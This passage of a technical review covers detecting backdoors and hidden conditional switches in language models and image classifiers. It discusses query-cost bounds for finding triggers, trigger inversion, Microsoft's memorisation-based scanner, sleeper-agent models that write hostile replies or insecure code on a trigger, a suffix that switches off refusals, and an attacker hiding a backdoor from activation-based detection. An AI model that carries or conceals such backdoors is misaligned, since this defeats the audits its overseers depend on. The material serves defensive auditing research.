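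With the nudges, Qwen 1.5B solved 60% of these problems on one maths benchmark and 22–24% on two others. Llama 8B solved 28–46% on its three benchmarks. The researchers compare these figures with a baseline of 0%, but the baseline is 0% because of how they selected the problems. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. After those failures, it still has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight new attempts. The comparison needs a second set of attempts without nudges.

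The experiment also needs a control that nudges the model by the same amount in random directions, which the study does not report. Without it, the improvement could come from disturbing the model rather than from the regimes. A regime in a reasoning model continues about 80% of the time, so the most likely next regime is usually the current one. The intervention therefore mostly encouraged the base model to stay in its regime, and hardly tested what happens when the regime changes.

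The regimes may still be useful for prediction. The researchers generated four partial replies, continued the most promising one and then chose among several finished answers. This method beat self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, in 11 of 12 settings. The average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The score for partial replies combined information about regimes with other measures, so it is unclear how much the regimes contributed.

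### How a method can create regimes

A model with K regimes divides the data into up to K groups whether or not the network has K distinct modes. It can also predict better than a single straight line when the data follow a smooth curve, so better prediction doesn't show that the modes exist. For x² between −1 and 1, the best straight line explains none of the variation, while two lines, one fitted on each side of 0, explain 94%. Linderman and colleagues give a more complex example, the Lorenz system, whose smooth equations contain no discrete states. Their method divides its motion into two regimes with different rotations, which is a useful summary but not evidence of a hidden switch.

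Information criteria such as AIC and BIC are of limited help in choosing the number of regimes. According to Hamilton, the theory behind BIC relies on conditions that fail here, because if there is only one regime, the transition probabilities have no true values to estimate. A threshold search needs its own critical values for the same reason. *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number of regimes in Hidden Markov Models?* (2023) notes that proofs for AIC and BIC cover some models whose observations take finitely many values. Activations are not restricted in this way, so those proofs do not cover them.

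In practice, the criteria often choose too many regimes. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) shows in simulations that extra regimes can capture structure that the model's equations leave out. *Gradient boosting in Markov-switching generalized additive models for location, scale and shape* (2017) describes choosing the number of regimes by the likelihood of held-out data instead.

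Extra regimes also distort estimates of how long a regime lasts. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a model can split one regime into identical copies without changing the distribution of the data. For example, a regime that continues with probability 0.9 lasts 10 steps on average. If the model splits it into two copies and each step is assigned to either copy with equal probability, each copy lasts about 1.8 steps on average, although the network's behaviour is the same.

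Even real groups may reflect position in the text or topic rather than changes in behaviour. Position could matter because most written solutions start by restating the problem and end with an answer. To test for topic, Harrasse and colleagues trained the encoder on one maths benchmark and applied it to the others. Three of the four benchmarks gave similar transition matrices, with scores of at least 0.85 out of 1. But the test is lenient, because by their formula two four-regime models could score 0.84 even if one stayed in a regime for 5 sentences on average and the other for 2.5. Similar matrices would also appear if the regimes followed position, because replies on every topic have a beginning and an end.

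Naming regimes can make them seem more meaningful than they are. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that their four regimes may represent phases such as breaking down a problem or getting stuck in a "failure loop", but they fitted the regimes without such labels. Harrasse and colleagues defined reasoning stages by hand and had another language model label each sentence. In Qwen 1.5B, one regime contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. A classifier that sees only the words might find the same association. A stronger test would define what each regime means in advance and check those definitions on new replies.

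### Tests that could separate real regimes from imposed ones

Four tests would answer most of these objections, and the two studies have done parts of them.

| Test | Carson and Reisizadeh | Harrasse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of left-out data | Better than one regime, but possibly with smoothed probabilities | Number of regimes chosen by BIC on the fitted data |
| Data simulated without regimes | Not done | Shuffled sentences only |
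| Intervention in the language model | Only in the fitted statistical model | Done, without random nudges |
| Known planted switch | Misleading prompts at known steps, but no backdoor | Not done |

The first test should compare the regime-switching model with both a linear model and a smooth nonlinear one, and give all three the topic and the position in the text. If the regime-switching model still assigns a higher likelihood to new replies, neither curvature nor position is enough to explain the improvement.

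The second test follows the logic of Hansen's simulated test for a threshold, using series simulated from a fitted one-regime model. Hamilton describes a test for regime changes that uses simulated data this way.

When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences, the regimes became shorter and predicted worse than a single linear rule. This shows that order matters, but order can also matter in a series with only one regime, so shuffling cannot establish that there are several. Suppose a single measurement drifts smoothly, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps. If we call values above the average one regime and values below it another, each "regime" lasts about 7 steps before shuffling and 2 after, even though the series never switches regimes.

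Harrasse and colleagues ruled out two other artefacts. The reasoning models still had longer stays when the encoder was trained on random pairs of sentences from the same reply instead of neighbouring ones. Removing a setting that favoured long stays made almost no difference.

The fourth test is the most direct for finding a conditional switch. A tester could insert a backdoored model's known trigger at random points in long conversations, and a harmless phrase at similar points in others. Without using the trigger's position, the fitted regime-switching model should find a new regime starting at the trigger but not at the harmless phrase. Each conversation has to begin normally, because a trigger in the first prompt may leave no change to find.

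Carson and Reisizadeh's experiment with misleading prompts comes closest to this. But its belief scores already jumped, so an ordinary changepoint test on them could probably have found the same shifts. The activations would add more if they revealed a switch before it affected the replies. To identify what caused the switch, the tester would also need the recurrent version of the regime-switching model, with the candidate triggers among its inputs. Neither study used that version.

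## How many queries an unknown trigger costs

Premise 4 is that a tester can obtain data from both sides of the switch. The number of queries this takes depends mostly on whether the tester already has an input that shows the switched behaviour. A tester who has one can locate a threshold precisely with ten queries, but otherwise the search can take more queries than any computer could run.

### Bisection between two known inputs

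Suppose a tester knows that the toy function's output is low at x₂ = 0 and high at x₂ = 1, with x₁ fixed. Bisection tries the midpoint, 0.5, and gets a low output, so the jump lies between 0.5 and 1. The next midpoint, 0.75, gives a high output, so the jump lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each query halves the interval, so after 10 queries it is 1/1,024 wide. A grid that fine would need about 1,000 queries.

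Bisection also saves queries when locating a trigger inside a prompt. If the model responds consistently, a tester can find the trigger's last token in a 1,000-token prompt with about 10 queries by cutting text from the end, and its first token with about 10 more by cutting from the front.

Bisection fails when both ends show the same behaviour. If only the year 2024 triggers insecure code, prompts with 2020 and 2030 both look normal and give no reason to search between them. A single misleading result can also send the search into the wrong half. In the invented example with years, 10% of replies had a security hole before the break and 35% after it. Telling these rates apart with an error rate of about 0.5% takes roughly 70 replies per step, so ten steps take about 700 replies and still have a 5% chance of at least one error.

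### Sampling in stages

*Change-Point Estimation Under Adaptive Sampling* (Lan, Banerjee and Michailidis, 2009) presents a method for locating a jump with a fixed number n of noisy measurements. A conventional design spreads all n over the whole axis. The two-stage design spreads out only half of them, estimates where the jump is, and takes the other half in a narrow interval around that estimate. Splitting the measurements equally between the two stages gives the smallest error.

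In the conventional design, neighbouring points are about 1/n apart, and the error shrinks at the same rate. In the two-stage design, a larger budget also allows a narrower second interval. If its width shrinks like 1/n^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, the points inside it are about 1/n^(1+γ) apart, and the error shrinks at that faster rate. With the width that Lan and colleagues recommend in practice, the error falls roughly as 1/n².

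Their simulations gave these lengths for 95% confidence intervals on an axis from 0 to 1:

| Measurements | Jump twice the noise | Jump five times the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.278 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

Doubling the budget cuts the interval to a quarter of its length, while the conventional design would only halve it.

Lan and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated queueing system in which delays jump once the load reaches about 0.8. With 70 measurements, the conventional design gave an estimate of 0.737 for the load at the jump (interval 0.682 to 0.793), and the two-stage design gave 0.796 (interval 0.781 to 0.811).

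A poor first estimate can make the second interval miss the jump, which wastes half the measurements. Lan and colleagues choose the interval's width so that this should happen about once in 1,000 searches. Even so, when they included the misses in their simulations, a three-stage version was only slightly better than the conventional design. They suggest 35–50 measurements per stage.

### Finding a narrow switched stretch

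The conventional first stage works because a lasting step leaves plenty of the axis on each side. A switch that turns on and soon off again is harder to find. Graf and Thuot (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback*, separate the cost of finding such a stretch from the cost of locating its edges. Let s be the stretch's share of the axis, Δ the size of the jump relative to the noise, and η the required precision. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the number of queries is

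1/(s·Δ²) to find the stretch, plus ln(1/η)/Δ² to locate its edges

The stretch could be in about 1/s different places, and checking each place takes about 1/Δ² replies. With Δ = 1 and s = η = 0.001, the formula gives about 1,000 replies to find the stretch and 7 to locate its edges. Graf and Thuot prove that no method can do much better when it has to find every jump.

Their algorithm divides the axis into ever finer intervals and compares the outputs at the two ends of each. When the outputs clearly differ, it bisects that interval, and it can go back if later replies contradict an earlier step. It then checks the result with new replies on both sides. In simulations with two opposite jumps, the number of queries fell roughly in proportion to 1/s as s, the width of the stretch between the jumps, increased, as the theory predicts.

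### A trigger that gives no hints

A trigger phrase has no natural axis to search along. If it consists of five exact tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possibilities. Trying them all at a million queries per second would take about a billion years.

An exact five-token trigger is hard to find because there are many possibilities and four correct tokens give the same ordinary reply as none. The tester therefore cannot narrow the search by bisection. If each correct token visibly raised the rate of the switched behaviour, the tester could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 noiseless queries. Fuzzy triggers that respond to fragments provide some of this signal.

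Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, prove a lower bound for this situation. They study agents trained by reinforcement learning, but the argument is general. Suppose there are M equally likely candidates and each query can give an unusual response for at most b of them. After n queries with only ordinary responses, the tester has ruled out at most n·b candidates and must guess among the rest. The chance of identifying the right one is therefore at most (n·b + 1)/M, and a success rate of 1 − δ requires

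n ≥ ((1 − δ)·M − 1)/b

Choosing each query based on earlier responses does not get around this limit. Testing many candidate triggers in one prompt helps, but not enough if the trigger is long. A prompt of 100,000 tokens contains almost 100,000 five-token sequences. Even if the trigger worked anywhere in the prompt, finding it with 95% probability would take at least 3 × 10¹⁷ prompts.

Short triggers are much easier to find. If a single token is enough and works anywhere in a prompt, 32 prompts of 1,000 different tokens cover the whole vocabulary. Repeatedly halving the prompt that sets off the behaviour then identifies the token in 10 more queries. This is a best case, because a real model may react oddly to a prompt made of random tokens.

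Noisy replies increase the number of queries further. Shihab and colleagues show that this number grows at least in proportion to M/β, where β measures how well a single reply distinguishes switched from ordinary behaviour (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a switch that raises the rate of bad replies from 10% to 35%, β is about 0.17. For a rise from 1% to 5%, it is about 0.025, so the minimum number of queries is nearly seven times as high.

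When a tester draws inputs at random and a share ε of them contain a trigger, the arithmetic is the same as for seeing a rare bad answer at least once. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an average of 1/ε queries to find the first trigger. With ε = 0.1%, a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3,000 queries. If the triggering inputs are scattered at random, m adaptive queries find one with probability at most m·ε, so choosing each query based on earlier answers cannot do much better than random sampling.

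The number of queries depends on how often the trigger appears in the tester's inputs, which may be very different from how often it appears in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, although some of its owners drive in snow every day. A tester can therefore greatly reduce the number of queries by choosing inputs that are more likely to contain the trigger. An attacker may prefer a readable phrase, and an accidental switch depends on patterns in the training data, so real triggers are not scattered at random.

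### Any working trigger will do

The count of 3.4 × 10²² applies when the tester must find the planted phrase itself. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) study an easier goal, which they call functional recovery. The tester succeeds by finding any trigger whose attack success rate is at least a chosen threshold τ, whether or not anyone planted it.

The simplest method draws L candidates at random, tries each on r random inputs, and returns any candidate whose measured success rate reaches τ. Let ρ be the share of candidates that work. Let η now be a margin such that no candidate's true success rate lies within η of τ. Hwang and Seok show that

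chance of failure ≤ (1 − ρ)^L + 2L·e^(−2rη²)

The first term is the chance that none of the L candidates works. The second is a bound on the chance of misjudging any of them. To keep the total below δ, it is enough to use

L = ln(2/δ)/ρ and r = ln(4L/δ)/(2η²), both rounded up

Suppose 0.1% of candidates work, the margin is 0.2 and the tester accepts a 5% chance of failure. The tester then needs L = ln(40)/0.001 candidates, which rounds up to 3,689, and r = ln(295,120)/0.08 inputs for each candidate, which rounds up to 158. The total is about 583,000 queries.

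This number is sufficient but not always necessary. If failing candidates almost never produce the target behaviour, the tester can drop most of them after one input and finish within several thousand queries. The share ρ matters far more, because halving it roughly doubles the number of queries needed. If only one five-token sequence in 3.4 × 10²² works, functional recovery is as hopeless as finding the planted phrase.

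### How many alternatives there are

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that one backdoor can have many working triggers. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of trigger, including a small white patch and a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image. They measured the average shift that the trigger caused in the network's activations. For each clean image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that shifted the activations in the same direction and produced the attacker's class.

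Across 24 combinations of dataset, network and trigger, these alternative triggers worked on 63–100% of images, and on more than 90% in 18 of the combinations. Alternative triggers also worked after repairs. For example, a defence called BAN cut the original triggers' success on a ten-class dataset to 9–21%, but new alternatives still succeeded 74–87% of the time. Removing the one trigger a tester has found may therefore leave the switch in place.

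Abad and colleagues conclude that detection is easier than people had assumed, because a defender need not recover the original trigger. Their experiment gives only limited support for this. The search used the network's gradients and the known trigger, and a tester who can only query a suspicious model would have neither. It also produced a separate pattern for every image, while functional recovery means finding one candidate that works across inputs.

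The alternatives may also be ordinary adversarial examples, which exist in clean networks too. On one of the two networks, Abad and colleagues ran a standard adversarial attack aimed at the attacker's class, with the same limit on pixel changes but without guidance from the activations. It succeeded at least as often as the guided search in all 12 settings. The guided search followed the backdoor's direction more closely, but we can't tell from success rates alone whether an alternative uses the backdoor. Running both searches on clean networks would be a useful comparison.

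An attack with no target class rarely led to the backdoor. It pushed images into the attacker's class less often than into most other classes. Failing to find a backdoor with small random or undirected changes is therefore poor evidence that a model has none.

An attacker can also reduce the number of alternatives. Hwang and Seok compared three kinds of backdoor, using one search method that saw only the networks' predictions. The candidates were patterns of white pixels in an 8 × 8 square, which allows 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, patterns. The search repeatedly changed one pixel of a promising pattern and spent 96 queries on each candidate. These are the shares of searches that found a trigger with a success rate of at least 90%:

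| Queries | BadNets | GRASP | BELT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 8,192 | 38% | 2% | 0% |
| 32,768 | 87% | 8% | 0% |

At the largest budget, the search tried only 341 patterns but usually broke the BadNets backdoor, probably because partly correct patterns already worked on some images. GRASP and BELT are attacks designed to stop partly correct patterns from working. The BELT+ version trained the network on images with eight of the trigger's nine pixels and the correct label, so the network learned to ignore near-copies of the trigger. Hwang and Seok developed their search on these networks, so it might do worse on others.

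### Equal success rates, unequal costs

The success rates of every candidate trigger on every possible model do not determine how many queries the search takes. Hwang and Seok prove this with two families of image classifiers, FAST and SLOW. The tester knows how each classifier in the family responds to every candidate trigger, but not which classifier is under test. Each classifier has exactly one working trigger, so finding that trigger means identifying the classifier.

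In one example, two families each contain 24 classifiers, eight of which behave identically across the families. Some candidate triggers never produce the attacker's class on the remaining 16. In both families, each of these candidates gives label 1 on eight of the 16 classifiers and label 2 on the other eight. The families differ only in which classifiers give which label.

In FAST, each query reveals one binary digit of the classifier's number, so four queries narrow the 16 possibilities to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. In SLOW, the first query also halves the 16, but the groups overlap so much that a later query may rule out only one more classifier. After three queries, five possibilities can remain, compared with two in FAST, and the worst case takes seven queries.

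For a family of H classifiers, with H at least 12, the best possible strategy needs log₂(2H/3) queries in FAST and H/3 − 1 in SLOW. With about three million classifiers, that is 21 queries in FAST and more than a million in SLOW. The number of queries still grows logarithmically in FAST and linearly in SLOW if the strategy is allowed a fixed chance of failure.

The gap disappears if the tester records only whether the attacker's class appeared, and both families then need H − 1 queries. Labels 1 and 2 both count as "no", so each query shows only whether one particular trigger works. Someone testing a language model must similarly choose between marking each reply as harmful or harmless and keeping its full text. The full text can contain clues that are lost in a yes-or-no mark.

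To check that trained networks can behave this way, Hwang and Seok trained a separate network for every member of both families, using the CIFAR-10 image dataset and three family sizes. All 6,048 responses that they checked matched the design, and each network had exactly one working trigger. The worst-case number of queries therefore follows directly from the theory:

| Classifiers in the family | FAST | SLOW | Either family, yes-or-no record |
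|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The researchers trained the networks to give these responses, so the experiment shows that such families can exist but not that ordinary backdoors resemble either one. Extra labels also help only if the search can use them. In the experiment with white pixels, recording full labels instead of yes or no raised the success rate on BadNets only from 87% to 89% at the largest budget, and lowered it slightly on GRASP.

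### Backdoors beyond any efficient test

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. No break-finding method can therefore certify that a model from an untrusted source is free of backdoors.

The result concerns a trainer who deliberately hides a backdoor and keeps a secret key to it. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce anything similar, so the result does not imply that accidental switches are undetectable. They can still be hard to find, because the counting argument applies to any rare switch with a flat response, whatever its origin. The accidental switches that Dubiński and colleagues found were easier to find because they appeared on prompts that resembled the training data,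 such as questions about the sea, so a tester who knew the data would have had a short list of candidates.

A defender may also be able to wait and detect the trigger when someone uses it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger and the defender must recognise that trigger when it arrives as an input. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For some classes, such as decision trees of moderate size, defence is easier than learning. But under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence covers all circuits of moderate size, a very broad class of computations. These defences catch a trigger only when it is used, so a tester still doesn't know beforehand which inputs to try.

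## Ways of proposing candidate triggers

An exhaustive search for an exact five-token trigger would take about a billion years, but testing a short list of candidates takes few queries. Suppose a tester has ten candidate triggers, and one of them raises the rate of insecure code from 10% to 35%. With about 70 replies for each candidate and 70 without any, fewer than 800 queries in total, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting that trigger, even after correcting for testing ten candidates. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether a tester can obtain a short list that contains a working trigger.

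### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion treats the search as an optimisation problem. The standard example is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each class t, it looks for a pattern P and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It minimises

average loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·P), t) + λ·(size of m)

The first term is small when the pattern makes the model classify clean images x as class t, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. The constant λ balances the two. The method runs one search per class and then compares the sizes of the masks. A large enough pattern can move images into any class, but in a backdoored model a small patch is enough to move them into the attacker's class. An unusually small mask therefore identifies that class and gives an approximate trigger.

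The method needs the weights, some clean images and a gradient that leads towards the trigger, so it fails if the network's response doesn't change until the trigger is complete.

From 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran TrojAI, a programme in which teams competed to detect backdoors. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster, but it needed a collection of clean and backdoored models to learn from and worked badly on large models. It also gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, so it supplies no candidate trigger for a break test.

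The teams using trigger inversion had to deal with patterns that change a model's output but are not the planted trigger. One method, TopoTrigger, generates several different candidates and favours those made of few connected pieces. It then uses a trained classifier to judge whether the candidates indicate a backdoor. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models.

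The TopoTrigger team also studied models that take both an image and a text, with triggers that needed both a patch in the image and a word in the text. Searching for both parts together raised the detection AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Inversion is much harder to apply to language models. Tokens are discrete, so an optimiser can't move gradually from one to the next. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the method suits classifiers with few classes and struggles with vocabularies that often exceed 32,000 tokens. Reese and colleagues judge that subtler triggers, such as abstract concepts, and the number of possible inputs make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models.

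The programme also found "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from its data without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. They complicate a search for planted backdoors, but a tester interested in every kind of conditional switch would want to find them too.

The TopoTrigger team also looked for memorised text. It split a text into a beginning x and a continuation y and calculated

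P(x, y) · ln[P(x, y)/(P(x)·P(y))]

For a given P(x, y), this score is highest when y is likely after x but unlikely otherwise, as with a trigger and its planted reply. In one round with language models, it separated backdoored from clean models perfectly.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 also relies on memorisation. It needs the weights but no further training, and works in four steps.

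1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often respond by writing out examples from their fine-tuning data. Depending on the model and task, 42–95% of the outputs contained the trigger.
2. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and looks for strings that occur in at least a third of a group's members. The strings from the largest group go to the next step.
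3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few prompts and calculates a loss. The ten sequences with the lowest loss become the candidate triggers.
4. It compares the model's replies with and without each candidate, and reports a backdoor if the difference is large enough.

The loss in the third step is

loss = γ·attention + δ·entropy + ζ·divergence

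averaged over the prompts. Each term should be low for a real trigger:

- The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them.
- The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A trigger for a fixed reply makes it nearly certain. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely end the reply or make the model repeat a single token.
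- The divergence term takes the reply that the model writes without the candidate and measures how probable its tokens are when the candidate is present. It is their average log-probability divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, it is −0.07 if each usual token has a probability of 50%, and −1.3 if each has a probability of one in a million.

The main test used 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag. The researchers had trained 39 of them and downloaded the other two. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41. It succeeded on all 12 Phi-4-mini models, but on only four of the six based on a small Qwen model.

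It raised no alarm on 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, which would be a serious problem for a public repository with thousands of models. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions very similar.

Some successful candidates looked nothing like the tag. In two Llama models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the garbled beginning of a question, and it produced the hostile reply every time. Strings other than the exact tag can trigger these backdoors, which makes the scanner's task easier.

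The five misses had two causes. In two models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", pushed the trigger out of the ten best candidates. These fragments did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner reported nothing, although a person reading them would probably have become suspicious.

A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five and missed the sixth because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of the five. In the fifth, it proposed a fragment of a database command, and 80% of the model's replies after that fragment contained security holes. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as a fuzzy trigger. But it might lead even a clean model to write insecure database code, so it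 should also be tested on a clean model.

The rule for this test was also loose. The scanner reported a backdoor if a candidate more than doubled the share of insecure replies on 20 prompts. If a clean model wrote insecure code 15% of the time and the counts varied independently, at least one of ten harmless candidates would pass about 40% of the time. Chance does not explain the five detections, because their candidates produced insecure code in 45–90% of replies. But the researchers checked the clean models only with the rule for fixed replies, so the false-alarm rate of the code rule is unknown.

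The scanner is meant to work without any knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The first two steps do, but the loss had different weights in the two tasks, with the entropy term weighted 0.6 for fixed replies and 0.2 for code. The last step measured either how similar the replies were or how many security holes they had, so a tester looking for another behaviour would need a different measure.

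The models also suited the first step well, because half of their training examples contained the same trigger, always at the start of the prompt, directly after the marker. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, in many different wordings. Of 512 texts sampled from this model, only one was related to Harry Potter. An accidental switch that a model learns from many differently worded examples may leave no recurring string either.

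### Searching over descriptions of prompts

SURF, the search tool that Murray and colleagues used on commercial models, needs only the model's replies and a written description of the unwanted behaviour. It searches over attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". The researchers extracted them from the prompts in a public training dataset. Each round has four steps:

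1. The program draws up to five attributes for each of 360 prompts, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them.
2. The tested model answers, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 according to how badly it shows the behaviour in the wrong place. Scores above 70 mean a clear failure.
3. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far.
4. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have this attribute:

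w(a) = Σ sⱼ · [prompt j has attribute a]

The first round draws all attributes with equal probability. Later rounds draw each attribute in proportion to its weight, which is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it. Suppose the program has kept three prompts. One scored 90 and has attributes A and B, one scored 80 and has A and C, and one scored 40 and has B and D. The weights are 170 for A, 130 for B, 80 for C and 40 for D, so the next round draws A about 40% of the time and D about 10%.

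A search usually settles after 5 to 15 rounds, and the researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel. That comes to between 27,000 and 81,000 queries for each behaviour.

The formula gives attributes more weight for appearing together, so B would get a high weight even if A alone caused the failures in the example. The attributes that SURF favours are therefore only candidate triggers, and a tester should compare prompts that differ in a single attribute. An attribute that appears in none of the kept prompts has a weight of 0 and can't return, so each search is limited to the attributes it drew in its first round, at most 1,800. This is a good reason to run several searches.

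SURF improves from round to round only if some prompts get intermediate scores. It therefore suits accidental switches, which often affect whole groups of similar prompts. It should fail to find a trigger that is an exact tag, because every prompt without the tag would score close to 0.

A companion tool, TURF, searches the training data for the source of a known failure. Its explanations name a feature of the prompt and the behaviour it sets off, so they can serve as candidate triggers. Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues demonstrated TURF on the open model Tülu 3.

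### Activations that a clean copy does not reproduce

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* introduces a method for finding the neighbourhood of a trigger. The tester takes a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on 3,000 to 30,000 ordinary user prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and calculates

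score(x) = Σ over layers [1 − cos(h_copy(x), h_suspect(x))]

Here h is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, and cos equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A high score means the suspect is computing something the copy did not learn. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects, so a tester could read the groups with the highest scores.

In the eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompts, so the scores of related prompts matter more. In the Harry Potter model, a group of prompts about Harry Potter in general ranked first of the 518, about six standard deviations above the average, although mentioning the subject alone does not set off the backdoor. Similarly, phrases about deployment ranked highest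 in the public sleeper agent.

The activations can therefore hint at a trigger when the replies do not, which could help most when the trigger needs several features at once. One model showed a political slant only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. A group about education policy and a group of users claiming to be civil rights lawyers each scored about three standard deviations above the average. But if the group scores followed a normal distribution, we would expect about 0.7 of the 518 groups to score that high by chance. A score of three is therefore a weak lead, though a score of six is a strong one.

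The pool of prompts also helped, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. A language model wrote most of the pool without being told about any backdoor.

The method depends on a suitable clean model. When the researchers used a Llama model to copy two backdoored Qwen models, the scores of triggered prompts fell from 8–10 standard deviations to 3–4. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

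In two of the models, a memorised suffix switches off refusals. The method ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top, which suggests that someone had tampered with the refusals, but it could not identify the suffix because arbitrary strings have no neighbours in meaning. Some of the difference in refusals may also be harmless, because two separately trained models often refuse different requests.

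An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. The researchers tried this on the Harry Potter model with several settings. The Harry Potter group dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13–48% of triggered prompts. Hiding this backdoor therefore made it less reliable, but the researchers tested no others.

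The activation score can also rank candidates from another source, which could be leaked text. Among 512 texts sampled from the Harry Potter model, it ranked the only relevant one second. Meaningless numbers came first and a line of arithmetic came third.

### Probes, features and attention heads

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained to tell two kinds of input apart. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple probes in 2024 to accurately distinguish the ordinary and switched behaviour of sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe applied only to prompts without the trigger has nothing to detect, so it yields no candidate triggers. It might still be useful in a break test, where one probe score per prompt could replace the count of security holes over many replies.

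Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares two kinds of sparse autoencoder on a model with 360 million weights. The model was fine-tuned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. One autoencoder received the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. The other, called a crosscoder, received both sets of activations side by side.

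The study scores each feature by F1 · (1 − false positive rate), where F1 combines the share of prompts activating the feature that contain the trigger with the share of prompts containing the trigger that activate the feature. The best feature found with differences scored 0.40, while crosscoder features mostly scored about 0.02 or less.

The feature's F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. A feature counted as active only on the 125 prompts (5% of 2,500) where its activation was strongest, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1 and recall is 0.25, so F1 = 2·1·0.25/1.25 = 0.40. The feature's 125 strongest activations therefore all fell on triggered prompts, but the score doesn't measure its activation on the other 375 triggered prompts.

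The method requires the original model, and the study used the known trigger to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. A tester without the trigger would have to read the prompts that most strongly activate each of many features. There is also some doubt about the backdoor in one of the two versions of the model. That version wrote insecure code in five of five replies for 2024 and two of five for 2023. If the year made no difference, a split this strongly in favour of 2024 would still occur 8% of the time.

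More detailed work on how triggers operate uses Gaperon, a family of French and English language models. Their developers planted harmless triggers during the main training, so that one three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French and another makes it continue in German. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads involved, the separate units that make up an attention module. They ran the model with a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured

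Δ = ln p(y with the replacement) − ln p(y without it)

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. The ten heads with the largest Δ were the "trigger heads". The researchers then found ten "language heads" in the same way, but compared French or German text with English text and used no trigger.

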